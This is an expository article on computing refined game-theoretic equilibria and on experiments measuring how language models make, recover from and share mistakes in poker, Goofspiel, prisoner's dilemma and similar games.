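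A single linear program is not enough to find an equilibrium in general-sum games. Each sequence must either have the minimum weight or be a best response, so the equilibrium conditions require products of two quantities to be zero. These products cancel out in zero-sum games, leaving a linear condition, but they remain in general-sum games. Solvers therefore have to use a method such as Lemke's algorithm, which moves from one basis to the next until it reaches a solution.

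The class PPAD consists of problems that one can solve by following a path from one end to the other. The path belongs to an enormous collection of paths in which every point has at most one predecessor and one successor. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, and each step is easy, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. PPAD-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

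Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. Every EFPE is a Nash equilibrium, so finding an EFPE is at least as hard, and Farina and Gatti proved that it is also PPAD-complete. An algorithm for finding one has to choose the trembles carefully. Gatti and Iuliano proposed an earlier algorithm in 2011, and one of its two versions favoured short sequences. Farina and Gatti found a one-player game in which that version chooses a line of play where the player can still make a mistake, instead of a longer one that is safe.

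### More than two players

Some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write down exactly. Etessami distinguishes two kinds of approximation. In the first, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. In the second, the strategies are numerically close to an exact equilibrium. Strategies of the first kind aren't guaranteed to be close to an exact equilibrium unless the permitted gain is extraordinarily small.

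Finding strategies of the first kind is PPAD-complete. Finding strategies of the second kind is in FIXPₐ, the class of problems of approximating a fixed point (a point that a function maps to itself) for functions built from basic arithmetic, maximum and minimum. Etessami's results for EFPE and QPE match those for Nash equilibrium, so refinement again does not make finding an equilibrium harder in theory.

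One can check a proposed Nash equilibrium by computing whether any player can gain by deviating. But Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen showed in 2010 that checking whether an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard with three players, which means that a fast method would also solve many other problems for which no fast method has been found in decades of research. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this remains true when all three players want the same thing. Finding a perfect equilibrium is easy in that case, because the players can choose the entry with the highest payoff after allowing for slips. Even so, a buyer who is told that a strategy is perfect may be unable to verify it.

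Games with identical interests are the simplest potential games. A potential game has a single function of all players' choices, called the potential. When one player alone changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Drivers choosing routes through a congested road network play such a game. If players take turns switching to better strategies, the potential rises each time, so they eventually reach an equilibrium. PLS is the class of problems solvable by local improvements like these, and the number of improvements may again be exponential.

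Anagnostides and colleagues adapt this procedure to refinements by treating ε as a symbol. Each payoff becomes a polynomial in ε, and a player compares two strategies by their constant terms first, then by their coefficients of ε, and so on. In theory, finding a refined equilibrium is as hard as finding an ordinary one. In road networks where all drivers share a start and a destination, one can find a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time.

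Slips can, however, make this search exponentially longer or exponentially shorter. In one example, two extra players can each choose d or e, and everyone receives a large reward if both choose e. If both start at d, neither gains by switching alone, so the other players may search for an exponentially long time before reaching an equilibrium. If each of the two allows for a slip by the other, both switch to e and the search soon ends. The same paper also has examples in which slips make the search exponentially longer.

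Choosing a small ε and assuming it is small enough is also riskier with many players. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games with 4n + 1 players in which this assumption can fail for every ε above 1/2^(2ⁿ), up to one half. With 41 players, that lower limit is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. At each such ε, the perturbed game has an equilibrium that is far from all the original game's Nash equilibria: for each Nash equilibrium, at least one probability differs by 1/2 or more. Every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so strategies computed at such an ε can be far from every perfect one.

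### Iterative methods

*Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) reports that linear programming becomes too slow or needs too much memory, even for ordinary equilibria, once a game tree exceeds about 100 million positions. For larger games, researchers use methods that pass through the tree repeatedly and improve the strategies a little each time. The best known is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). For every action, it keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by choosing it, and plays the actions with high totals more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies converges to an equilibrium.

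CFR gives little weight to positions that the opponent rarely allows, which are often the positions that follow a mistake. In 2017, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm modified CFR so that players must choose every action with at least a fixed probability ξ. This makes the algorithm visit the whole game tree and correct bad play everywhere in it.

Kroer and colleagues apply the same idea to smoothing methods. An exact best response can change abruptly. In matching pennies, for example, it switches from always tails to always heads if the opponent's frequency of heads rises from 49 to 51 per cent. Smoothing penalises extreme strategies so the response changes gradually, then reduces the penalty step by step. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. To include slips, the method replaces each probability p at an information set with n actions by (1 − nξ)p + ξ. With three actions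 and ξ = 0.01, a probability of 0 becomes 0.01 and a probability of 1 becomes 0.98.

They tested this on an enlarged version of Leduc poker. For each information set, they assumed that play had reached it and measured how much the player could gain by switching to a best response from there on. The largest such gain was about a hundred times smaller with suitable slips than with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, or with smoothing alone. Values of ξ between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. At 0.001, the method was slow to improve play in rarely reached positions, and at 0.05 or more, the slips themselves hurt the player's results.

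Both methods keep ξ fixed, so they approach an equilibrium of the perturbed game rather than an EFPE. The resulting strategies also include the player's own forced slips. With three actions and ξ = 0.01, the player slips at least two per cent of the time at each decision, which gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one slip in ten decisions. Kroer and colleagues accordingly found that exploitability in the original game eventually stopped falling, however long the algorithm ran. They suggested reducing ξ over time but left open how fast.

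Bernasconi and colleagues partly answered this question in 2022 with an iterative method that converges to an exact EFPE in two-player zero-sum games. It combines minimum probabilities of ε with a penalty like the one used in smoothing. The penalty ensures that each perturbed game has only one equilibrium, which the algorithm can follow as both ε and the penalty shrink. The method has "last-iterate convergence", meaning that the current strategies converge, not just their average.

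The penalty must shrink to zero faster than the slips do. Otherwise it can outweigh the small differences in payoff that the slips create, and the limit may be an unrefined Nash equilibrium. Logit quantal response equilibrium, which partly inspired the method, has the same problem. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that their method avoids this problem if the penalty is always smaller than a sufficiently high power of ε.

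In tests on small card games, the average possible gain per information set was orders of magnitude lower with this method than with CFR. It was also lower than with versions of the method that kept ε at 0.01 or 0.001. The method's overall exploitability was lower than CFR's in the simplest poker game, about the same in Leduc poker and higher in Goofspiel. The theory guarantees that exploitability falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. It gives no such rate for the distance to an EFPE, so a user who stops the program can't tell how close the strategy is to a refined one. The basis-stability test provides this certainty, but only for games small enough for linear programming.

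An equilibrium at a fixed ε can also be the goal itself. Farina and Gatti point out that it describes players, such as robots, that cannot execute every move perfectly, and that it can be computed in polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games.

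## Do refined strategies do better against fallible opponents?

In Farina and Sandholm's tests, refined strategies took 10 to 100 times as long to compute as ordinary equilibrium strategies, so it matters how much better they do against fallible opponents. Both kinds guarantee the value of a two-player zero-sum game, so their payoffs can differ only after an opponent makes a mistake.

That difference can be large because, as Kroer and colleagues point out, an ordinary equilibrium strategy may give back everything the opponent has just lost. In the first game between Black and White, for example, the reply l gives back 5 of the 6 that White gained from Black's slip to b. How often this happens depends on which mistakes opponents make and which of the many equilibrium strategies an ordinary solver returns.

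### Matches against half-trained programs

Farina and Sandholm tested this directly in 2021. They ran counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) for 10,000 iterations and used the strategies it produced along the way as opponents, which ranged from poor early on to close to equilibrium later. They measured the expected payoffs of a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE) strategy and two unrefined equilibrium strategies against each opponent. The unrefined strategies came from the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX. They did this for both players in six games: three sizes of Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's dice and the poker endgame from the Libratus match.

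The refined strategies usually earned more. Farina and Sandholm plot the difference as a percentage of the game's value. The axis labels go up to 1 per cent for Goofspiel, 100 per cent for Liar's dice, 50 or 100 per cent for the largest Leduc game, depending on the player, and 500 per cent for the first player in the endgame. These labels indicate only the rough size of the differences, not the average gain.

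A large percentage gain can also be small in absolute terms. If a nearly even game is worth 0.1 chips per hand to one side, a gain of 100 per cent is only 0.1 chips per hand. Goofspiel probably shows such small differences because its opponents were less exploitable. Their exploitability is plotted on a scale that ends near 0.2 times the game's value, compared with about ten times in the other three games.

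In the endgame, the comparison with Gurobi is more reliable than the one with CPLEX. CPLEX's solution violated some of the optimality conditions, probably because of numerical instability, so part of the refined strategy's advantage over that solution may come from a faulty calculation.

The refined strategy did not always do better. In Liar's dice, an unrefined strategy earned more against opponents whose exploitability was up to about three times the game's value. This is consistent with the theory, because an ordinary solver may happen to return a strategy that suits a particular opponent's mistakes.

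This can happen in Ganzfried's small poker game. If the opponent mistakenly bets $1 only with losing hands, calling two thirds of the time gains 1/3 of a dollar per bet, three times as much as calling at the rate given by observable perfect equilibrium. But if the opponent bets $1 only with winning hands, calling two thirds of the time gains nothing. One-sided QPE allows both calling rates, so in this game it doesn't prevent a solver from happening to choose the one that does worse against a particular opponent.

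Farina and Sandholm call their experiment a "smoke test", a quick check that the idea works at all, and warn against taking it as proof of an advantage over people. Half-trained programs make mistakes in many parts of the game at once, whereas a person may play most positions well but repeat one particular mistake, such as forgetting that checking is an option. Refined strategies are designed for vanishingly rare mistakes, and the theory leaves open whether they also do better against opponents who make mistakes often. In this test, they usually did.

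### A simpler refinement

Excluding weakly dominated strategies may provide much of the benefit with less computation. Farina and Sandholm cite a 2013 study by Ganzfried and Sandholm in which an equilibrium without such strategies performed better in poker than an unrefined one. In a later experiment they cite, it did as well as the trembling-hand refinements with a fraction of the computation. That experiment covered only small games, because nobody could compute the trembling-hand refinements for larger ones at the time.

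Finding an undominated equilibrium strategy takes little computation because two ordinary linear programs are enough, and neither contains an ε that has to shrink to zero. The first finds the value of the game. The second finds, among the strategies that guarantee this value, the one with the highest expected payoff against a fixed opponent who plays every action with positive probability. Any strategy that weakly dominated this one would also guarantee the value and would do strictly better against this opponent, so the second program would have selected it instead.

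The result depends on the fixed opponent. In Farina's card game with the gift, the second program's solution is to guess "ace of spades" if this opponent almost always hands over the $1,000 after that guess is wrong and never after the opposite guess. A trembling-hand refinement excludes this guess because it assumes the opponent also plays well after a first mistake. This theoretical advantage made little difference in the small-game experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on games as large as the Libratus endgame.

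The existing experiments give a user little help in choosing among the many refinements that Ganzfried lists as computable in polynomial time.

### Measuring weaknesses without an opponent

Researchers more often evaluate refined strategies by calculating the regret at each information set than by playing matches. This regret is how much the player could gain from there by switching to a best response. Kroer and colleagues used this measure in their enlarged Leduc game, where unrefined methods had high regret even relative to the maximum possible, 22 chips. In *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) likewise report that their modified version of CFR has much better refinement properties and finds an equilibrium about as fast as standard methods. Bernasconi and colleagues use the average regret over all information sets, which they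 describe as the standard practical measure.

Low regret everywhere means that a strategy has no obvious weakness after an unexpected move, but it does not show how much the strategy would earn, because the measure ignores how often opponents reach each position. A reply that wastes 5 chips loses an average of 0.0005 chips per game if opponents reach that position once in 10,000 games, and 0.5 chips if they reach it once in ten. The measure also assumes that the opponent follows the computed strategy afterward, but an opponent who has just made one mistake may well make another.

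According to *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), opponents' deviations can "significantly degrade" the performance of equilibrium strategies. The paper studies two-player zero-sum games, where this can only mean that exact equilibrium strategies miss possible gains.

### Solving the rest of the game during play

Refinement can also help a program against an opponent who makes no mistakes, if the program solves the game piece by piece. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show this in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. Games like no-limit Texas hold'em are too large to solve in full detail, so programs compute a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint. During play, they use subgame solving to calculate a better strategy for the part that lies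 ahead. Kubíček and his co-authors consider this technique the main reason programs achieved superhuman play in no-limit hold'em and in dark chess, where players do not see the whole board.

A subgame in this sense is broader than one in Selten's definition. It starts from all the positions consistent with what both players have publicly observed. In poker, it includes every hand either player might hold.

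To solve a subgame, the program needs the probability of each hand the opponent might hold, which depends on how the opponent has played so far. The simplest approach is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint. This is called unsafe solving because an opponent who has played differently may hold quite different hands, and the new strategy can then be more exploitable than the blueprint.

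Researchers remove this assumption by using a gadget game, which adds a decision for the opponent at the start of the subgame. In the most common version, the resolving gadget, the opponent knows their own hand and can either enter the subgame or opt out and receive what a best response to the blueprint would have earned from there. If the program's new strategy gave the opponent more than this with any hand, the opponent would enter with that hand. An optimal strategy for the program therefore doesn't give the opponent more, so replacing the blueprint with it does not increase exploitability.

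### The blueprint that forfeits

Kubíček and colleagues show the weakness of this method with a variant of matching pennies. Player 2 chooses heads or tails. Without seeing this choice, Player 1 chooses heads or tails, or forfeits. Player 1 gets 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting, and Player 2 gets the negative of these payoffs. Player 1 should never forfeit, since heads and tails both earn at least 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time and tails half the time, so the value of the game is 1/2.

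Suppose Player 1's blueprint is to forfeit half the time and choose heads half the time. With this blueprint, Player 1 earns an average of 0 if Player 2 has chosen heads and −1/2 if Player 2 has chosen tails. Player 1 tries to improve the blueprint by solving the resolving gadget game. In this game, Player 2 can opt out, which gives Player 1 the blueprint's average payoff against Player 2's choice.

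Because Player 2 can always opt out, Player 1 cannot earn more than these amounts in the gadget game. Any strategy that earns at least these amounts after both heads and tails is therefore optimal there. All four strategies below qualify, including the blueprint.

| Player 1's strategy | Payoff if Player 2 chose heads | Payoff if Player 2 chose tails | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
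| Forfeit half the time, otherwise heads | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heads 75%, tails 25% | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A solver can stop at any of these strategies because each is part of an equilibrium of the gadget game. In that equilibrium Player 2 always opts out, so Player 1's choice doesn't affect the payoffs. But Player 2 can't opt out of the real game, so Player 1 always has to choose. If Player 2 knows that Player 1 is using the first strategy, Player 2 will choose tails every time.

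Refinement helps here even against a rational opponent, because a position that is off the equilibrium path in the gadget game can be on it in the real game. In the earlier examples, an unrefined strategy played badly only in positions that a rational opponent would never allow.

### Gadget game sequential equilibrium

Kubíček and colleagues propose a refinement that requires trembles only at the added decisions. A prior gives a positive weight π(a) to each action a that the opponent can take at these decisions. In the perturbed gadget game, the opponent must take each of these actions with probability at least επ(a). A gadget game sequential equilibrium is an equilibrium that remains as ε goes to zero. Since the opponent always enters the subgame with at least a small probability, the program's strategy there affects its payoff.

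This is less demanding than the older refinements because no player has to make a mistake inside the subgame. It is also easier to compute because, as with one-sided QPE, ε appears only in the linear program's objective, and a small change to CFR is enough to approximate the equilibrium.

In the matching-pennies example, the refinement removes forfeiting, because heads and tails both earn more than forfeiting whenever Player 2 enters. If the prior makes entry equally likely after heads and tails, Player 1 can choose any mixture of the two. If it makes entry even slightly more likely after heads, Player 1 should always choose heads. Always choosing heads halves the blueprint's exploitability but still leaves it at 1/2.

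The choice of prior therefore matters. Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, some refined equilibrium is at least as good in each situation the opponent could be in when the subgame starts. A solver can therefore search only refined equilibria without missing the best strategies, but a poor prior may still lead it to a mediocre one.

They recommend taking the prior from the opponent's part of the blueprint, so that the program prepares most for the hands the opponent would usually hold at that point. In their tests, they kept every weight in the prior at 0.001 or higher. Unsafe solving relies on the same information, but here the program uses it only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

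The max-margin gadget game, an earlier attempt to improve on the resolving gadget game, maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint across all the opponent's situations. In the matching-pennies example, this leads Player 1 to choose heads 75 per cent of the time, which improves the payoff by 3/4 whichever side Player 2 chose. But the blueprint was weaker after tails, so an equal improvement leaves Player 1 still weaker after tails. The best equilibria of the resolving gadget game can therefore be less exploitable than any equilibrium of the max-margin version. The max-margin version does not always exclude bad strategies either. In another example, both gadget games allow one strategy with zero exploitability and another with an exploitability of 4/9, in a game whose value is 7/9.

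Refinement cannot fix every blueprint. Suppose Player 1's blueprint in rock-paper-scissors is to always play rock, which beats scissors every time. Both gadget games require the new strategy to do at least as well against scissors, and the only strategy that does is to always play rock. The blueprint is therefore the only solution, even though an opponent who plays paper beats it every time.

### Tests on three games

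Kubíček and colleagues tested their method on Leduc poker and on small versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different points in a CFR run and generated 20 more by choosing probabilities at random at every information set. They then replaced each blueprint's strategy in every subgame that started at a certain stage of the game, such as after the public card in Leduc, and measured the exploitability of the combined strategy.

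They solved the resolving and max-margin gadget games without a prior, with a uniform prior and with the blueprint as the prior. Adding a prior did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases by more than 50 per cent. The reductions were larger in the resolving game. The max-margin game did better in many cases without a prior, but the resolving game did better in Leduc when a prior was added. Solving the games by linear programming gave similar results.

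Unsafe solving did well when the blueprint was poor but became less effective as the blueprint improved. With poor blueprints, the resolving gadget game with the blueprint prior performed about as well as unsafe solving, and it never risked making a good blueprint worse. The modified CFR needed more iterations to converge, but even when stopped early it did no worse than the version without a prior.

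Exploitability measures the loss to a perfect opponent, so these results do not show how well the strategies exploit mistakes. Kubíček and colleagues also matched the methods against one another in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice. The programs looked only one move ahead and used trained estimates of how the rest of the game would go. Each method's score was its lowest win rate against any rival.

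In Goofspiel, unsafe solving did well and the max-margin version did poorly, while the reverse was true in Liar's dice. The resolving version with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both. All these opponents were meant to approximate an equilibrium, so their mistakes were unlike those of a careless person. Kubíček and colleagues leave full-size Texas hold'em and dark chess to future research.

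### People, language models and general-sum games

No published experiment appears to have compared refined and unrefined strategies against people or language models. Farina and Sandholm leave human opponents to future work because such experiments are complex to set up. They could compute expected payoffs against programmed opponents, whose strategies they knew. People's strategies are unknown, so payoffs against them have to be estimated from actual play, where luck can hide a small gain. Suppose refinement gains 0.05 chips per hand and the standard deviation of results is 5 chips per hand. Each strategy would then have to play about 80,000 hands for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

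Language models can play that many hands more easily. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played against an exact equilibrium strategy in 27 solved games, and the most advanced ones broke even. The experiment did not compare refined with unrefined strategies. A model that breaks even may still make mistakes that a refined strategy could exploit. In Ganzfried's poker game, for example, a mistaken $1 bet can cost nothing against one equilibrium strategy and 1/9 of a dollar against another.

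The evidence for refinement therefore comes from two-player zero-sum games, mostly small ones, played against programmed opponents. In *Strategy Effectiveness of Game-Theoretical Solution Concepts in Extensive-Form General-Sum Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Gatti set out to compare how well different solution concepts work in play when games are general-sum. They noted that nobody had done this before, so users had no guideline for choosing an algorithm.

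Gains measured in zero-sum games may not carry over to games that aren't zero-sum, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff against every opponent. Refinement does not restore that guarantee. In the Battle of the Sexes, both outcomes in which the players meet are strict equilibria, so both survive every refinement based on vanishingly small mistakes. Two programs with refined strategies can therefore play different equilibria and fail to meet.

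## How AI agents err in games

The equilibrium concepts differ mainly in what they assume about mistakes. Trembling-hand concepts assume that mistakes are rare and independent. Proper equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium also assume that a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. None of them covers an opponent who can provoke mistakes. Recent experiments with language models and older ones with Go programs make it possible to check each assumption.

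### How often language models err

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) recorded almost 1.2 million decisions by three small open-weight language models: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). The models played five small zero-sum games with hidden information against four opponents, including one that always bet and one that followed an equilibrium strategy. The games are small enough to solve almost exactly, so the researchers could value every available action. The table gives the share of decisions in which the model chose an action worth within 0.01 payoff units of the best one.

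| Game | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| Leduc poker | 88% | 83% | 88% |
| Goofspiel (four cards) | 65% | 21% | 66% |
| Liar's dice | 68% | 45% | 57% |
| Dark Hex (opponent's stones hidden) | 68% | 77% | 48% |
| Overall | 73% | 57% | 68% |

The models chose a worse action in 27 to 43 per cent of their decisions. In the game between Row and Column, an error rate of one per cent is enough that Row should stop relying on Column. Some of the models' errors made little difference to the payoff. Others may not be errors at all, because the values used to rank actions assume equilibrium play from then on, so a move that exploits a weak opponent can be counted as an error. But a comparison with random play suggests that many were serious. In 39 of the 180 match-ups across all models, games, opponents and three memory settings, the model's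 choices were reliably worse than random ones.

Many of the errors also don't look like slips in a sound plan. When each model always gave its most likely answer, OLMo ignored its card in Kuhn poker, and Mistral did the same in Leduc poker. The equilibrium strategy required different actions in different situations in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of these the model always took the same action. A player that ignores its card has an error rate of 100 per cent when it holds certain cards. Part of this rigidity comes from always selecting the most likely answer. With a little randomness in the answers, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 to 5 out of the 46 that allowed a comparison.

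Kingston and colleagues also tested play off the equilibrium path, where refinements are meant to help. In three games, they used scripted opening moves to put each model in positions that the equilibrium strategy almost never reaches. They then measured how far the model's choices were from that strategy with a small tremble added, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Of the nine combinations of model and game, three were closer to this strategy than random play was, three were further away, and three were too uncertain to classify. In liar's dice, OLMo's distance was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for random play. A large distance does not necessarily mean a large loss, since several replies can be equally good after a mistake. Still, the results give no sign that these models have sound strategies for unexpected positions.

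The *GENSTRAT* experiment showed that more advanced models do better, but nobody appears to have published a decision-by-decision record of this kind for the strongest current models.

### Good information, bad moves

In a sequential equilibrium, players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best action given those beliefs. Language models can fail at either step. Kingston and colleagues asked models, in a separate prompt, how likely they thought each possible hidden card or die was. The stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct beliefs against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. An agent that ignored its opponent's actions and kept its initial beliefs would have been closer on average, at about 0.2 on the same scale.

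The models' actions also matched their stated beliefs poorly. In match-ups where the action mostly responded to the situation, Qwen chose a best response to its own stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral 17 points more often, and OLMo 4 points less often. The two prompts described the opponent differently, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B to find where their play goes wrong. The models played repeated games with two actions per player, against opponents who drew their actions from a fixed distribution. A simple linear predictor could estimate that distribution fairly well from each model's activations. A best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per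 cent of games. Llama's own play achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on the estimate would have captured 96 per cent of the remaining improvement.

One reason for this gap between information and action was the models' preference for the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled "A", but much less when it was labeled "B". Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the position in the list. The gap was smaller in a newer commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, where it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

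This kind of bias fits none of the usual models of error. It is too common to be a tremble, and it depends on a label that does not affect the payoffs.

### Do costlier errors happen less often?

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, found that models respond to payoffs, some more strongly than people do. They had four open-weight models play all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. The models chose the action that game theory recommends between 71 and 89 per cent of the time. The choices of two versions of Qwen2.5 and of Llama 3.1 depended about twice as strongly on the difference in payoffs as those of people who played the same games.

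This is weaker support for quantal response equilibrium than it looks, because the payoff difference assumes an opponent who picks either action with equal probability, and the models followed it even where it led them to the wrong action. Here is such a game, with Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Row plays Down | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

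Left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row should expect Left and play Up. But if Column chose at random with equal odds, Up would earn Row 2 on average and Down would earn 3. A Row player that assumes Column chooses this way will play Down, and the more sensitive it is to payoffs, the more reliably it will make this mistake. In a quantal response equilibrium, greater sensitivity makes the mistake less likely, because players correctly anticipate what the others do.

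The models' activations suggest the same diagnosis, since Ferraz and colleagues could recover a model's own incentive from them but not its opponent's. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, reasons at length before it answers, and its choices resembled those of a player who thinks one step further by working out what a payoff-seeking opponent would do. All payoffs in these games lie between 1 and 4, so the experiment does not show whether models take more care when a mistake would be disastrous.

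In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and varied the stakes by multiplying all penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. In equilibrium both players always defect, and the logit formula implies that higher stakes should make departures from this rarer. Mistral Large did defect more as the stakes rose, but GPT-4o defected more as they fell, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. The prompts told some of the agents to be cooperative, so not every act of cooperation was a mistake.

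If players made harmful errors less often than minor ones, a player who keeps losing to the same simple opponent should eventually adjust. Zheng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 at rock-paper-scissors against two bots with fixed rules. One bot repeated its choice after a loss and switched after a win to the option that its last choice would have beaten. On average, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost against this bot, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost about 20 more than it won. The models did better than people against the other bot, which repeated its choice after a win.

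Neither bot tried to exploit its opponent. A player who mixed the three options in the equilibrium proportions would have broken even in points, on average, against either one. The models fell 15.6 points behind the first bot because they kept using rules of thumb that happened to do badly against its rule.

### Recovering from a slip

In repeated games, the harm from a slip depends on how the players react to it. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither slips.

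Suppose Player 1 defects once by accident. In the next round, Player 2 copies the defection, while Player 1 copies Player 2's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3. A second slip can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, and either pattern lasts until the next slip. In a long match, all four combinations of moves come up equally often, so each player averages 2.25.

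This average does not depend on the slip rate. Even a rate of one in a million produces it if the match is long enough. The average payoff therefore stays at 2.25 as the slip rate approaches zero, but it is 3 if players never slip.

Generous tit-for-tat limits the damage by forgiving a defection with probability g. After a slip, each further act of retaliation happens with probability 1 − g, so the expected number of retaliations is (1 − g)/g. At g = 1/3, that is two retaliations instead of an endless series. A higher g would end the retaliation sooner but make deliberate defection profitable. An opponent who defects once on purpose gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next if the player retaliates. The average gain is 2 − 3(1 − g), which is positive when g exceeds 1/3. As in the game with A, B and C, a player who forgives too often gives opponents a reason to fake mistakes.

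Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. Suppose both players use it and Player 1 defects by mistake. Player 1 gets 5 and defects again, while Player 2 gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so they return to cooperation after two rounds without mutual cooperation. But the strategy deters exploitation poorly, because an opponent who always defects against it earns an average of 3, as much as from mutual cooperation.

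Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested how well language models allow for slips when they plan ahead. Two models that are now old, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote strategies for this game in plain language, and the researchers turned these into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and in some matches every move had an independent 10 per cent chance of being flipped. The table compares the average results for pairs of strategies that the models wrote when told to be cooperative with those calculated mathematically for the standard strategies.

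| Both players use | Average without flips | Average with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT-4o, basic prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, real-world story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

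Flipped moves alone would lower unconditional cooperators' payoffs by 0.11 per round, and any further loss comes from how players react to the flips. With the basic prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies did worse than plain tit-for-tat when moves were flipped. They played almost perfectly with each other when no moves were flipped, so a test without errors would not have revealed the problem. They handled flips much better when the prompt described the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, before explaining the rules. Willis and colleagues suggest that the story helped Claude recognise that an aggressive move might be an accident.

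Slips also helped aggressive strategies spread. The researchers simulated populations of 12 players, four each with aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, in which successful players were more likely to be copied. When the models had first criticised and revised their own strategies, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 16 of 100 runs without slips and 37 with them. For ChatGPT-4o, the figure rose from 19 to 28. If all strategies did equally well, aggressive ones would take over in about 33 runs. The proposed explanation is that deliberate defections are harder to detect when accidental ones also occur.

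Huynh and colleagues also added noise, at a rate of 5 per cent, to artificial sequences of moves, which they used to train programs that recognise strategies. The best program classified about 94 per cent of these noisy sequences correctly. When they applied it to games that language models had played without added noise, and kept only the confident classifications, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This hints that those models might recover from a slip within a few rounds, but the study did not test it.

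### The same model with a different prompt

An agent's error rate is useful only if it still holds in deployment. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff, then had them play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers wrote this description as prose, a bulleted list or a table, without changing its meaning. Changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by one point.

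Kingston and colleagues saw a similar change when they revised their own prompts. With an earlier version, OLMo's choices in Kuhn poker mostly depended on the situation and Mistral's did not. With the final version, the two models' results were reversed.

In the theory, a player's error rate depends only on the player, or at most on the player and the payoffs. For language models, it seems to depend on the combination of model, prompt and sampling settings. Developers who measure it should therefore test the exact configuration they will deploy, and test again after any change. This takes more work than estimating a single precision parameter, but it is feasible because a language model can play thousands of test games.

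### When errors are shared

Copies of one model share the same weights, so we might expect them to make the same mistakes. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, observed this in repeated games between copies of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one of the games, Harmony, the players have no conflict, and action A is better for each player whatever the other does. In 591 of 600 ten-round matches between copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, both players switched between A and B every round. In 73 per cent of those matches, both made the mistake of playing B in the same rounds.

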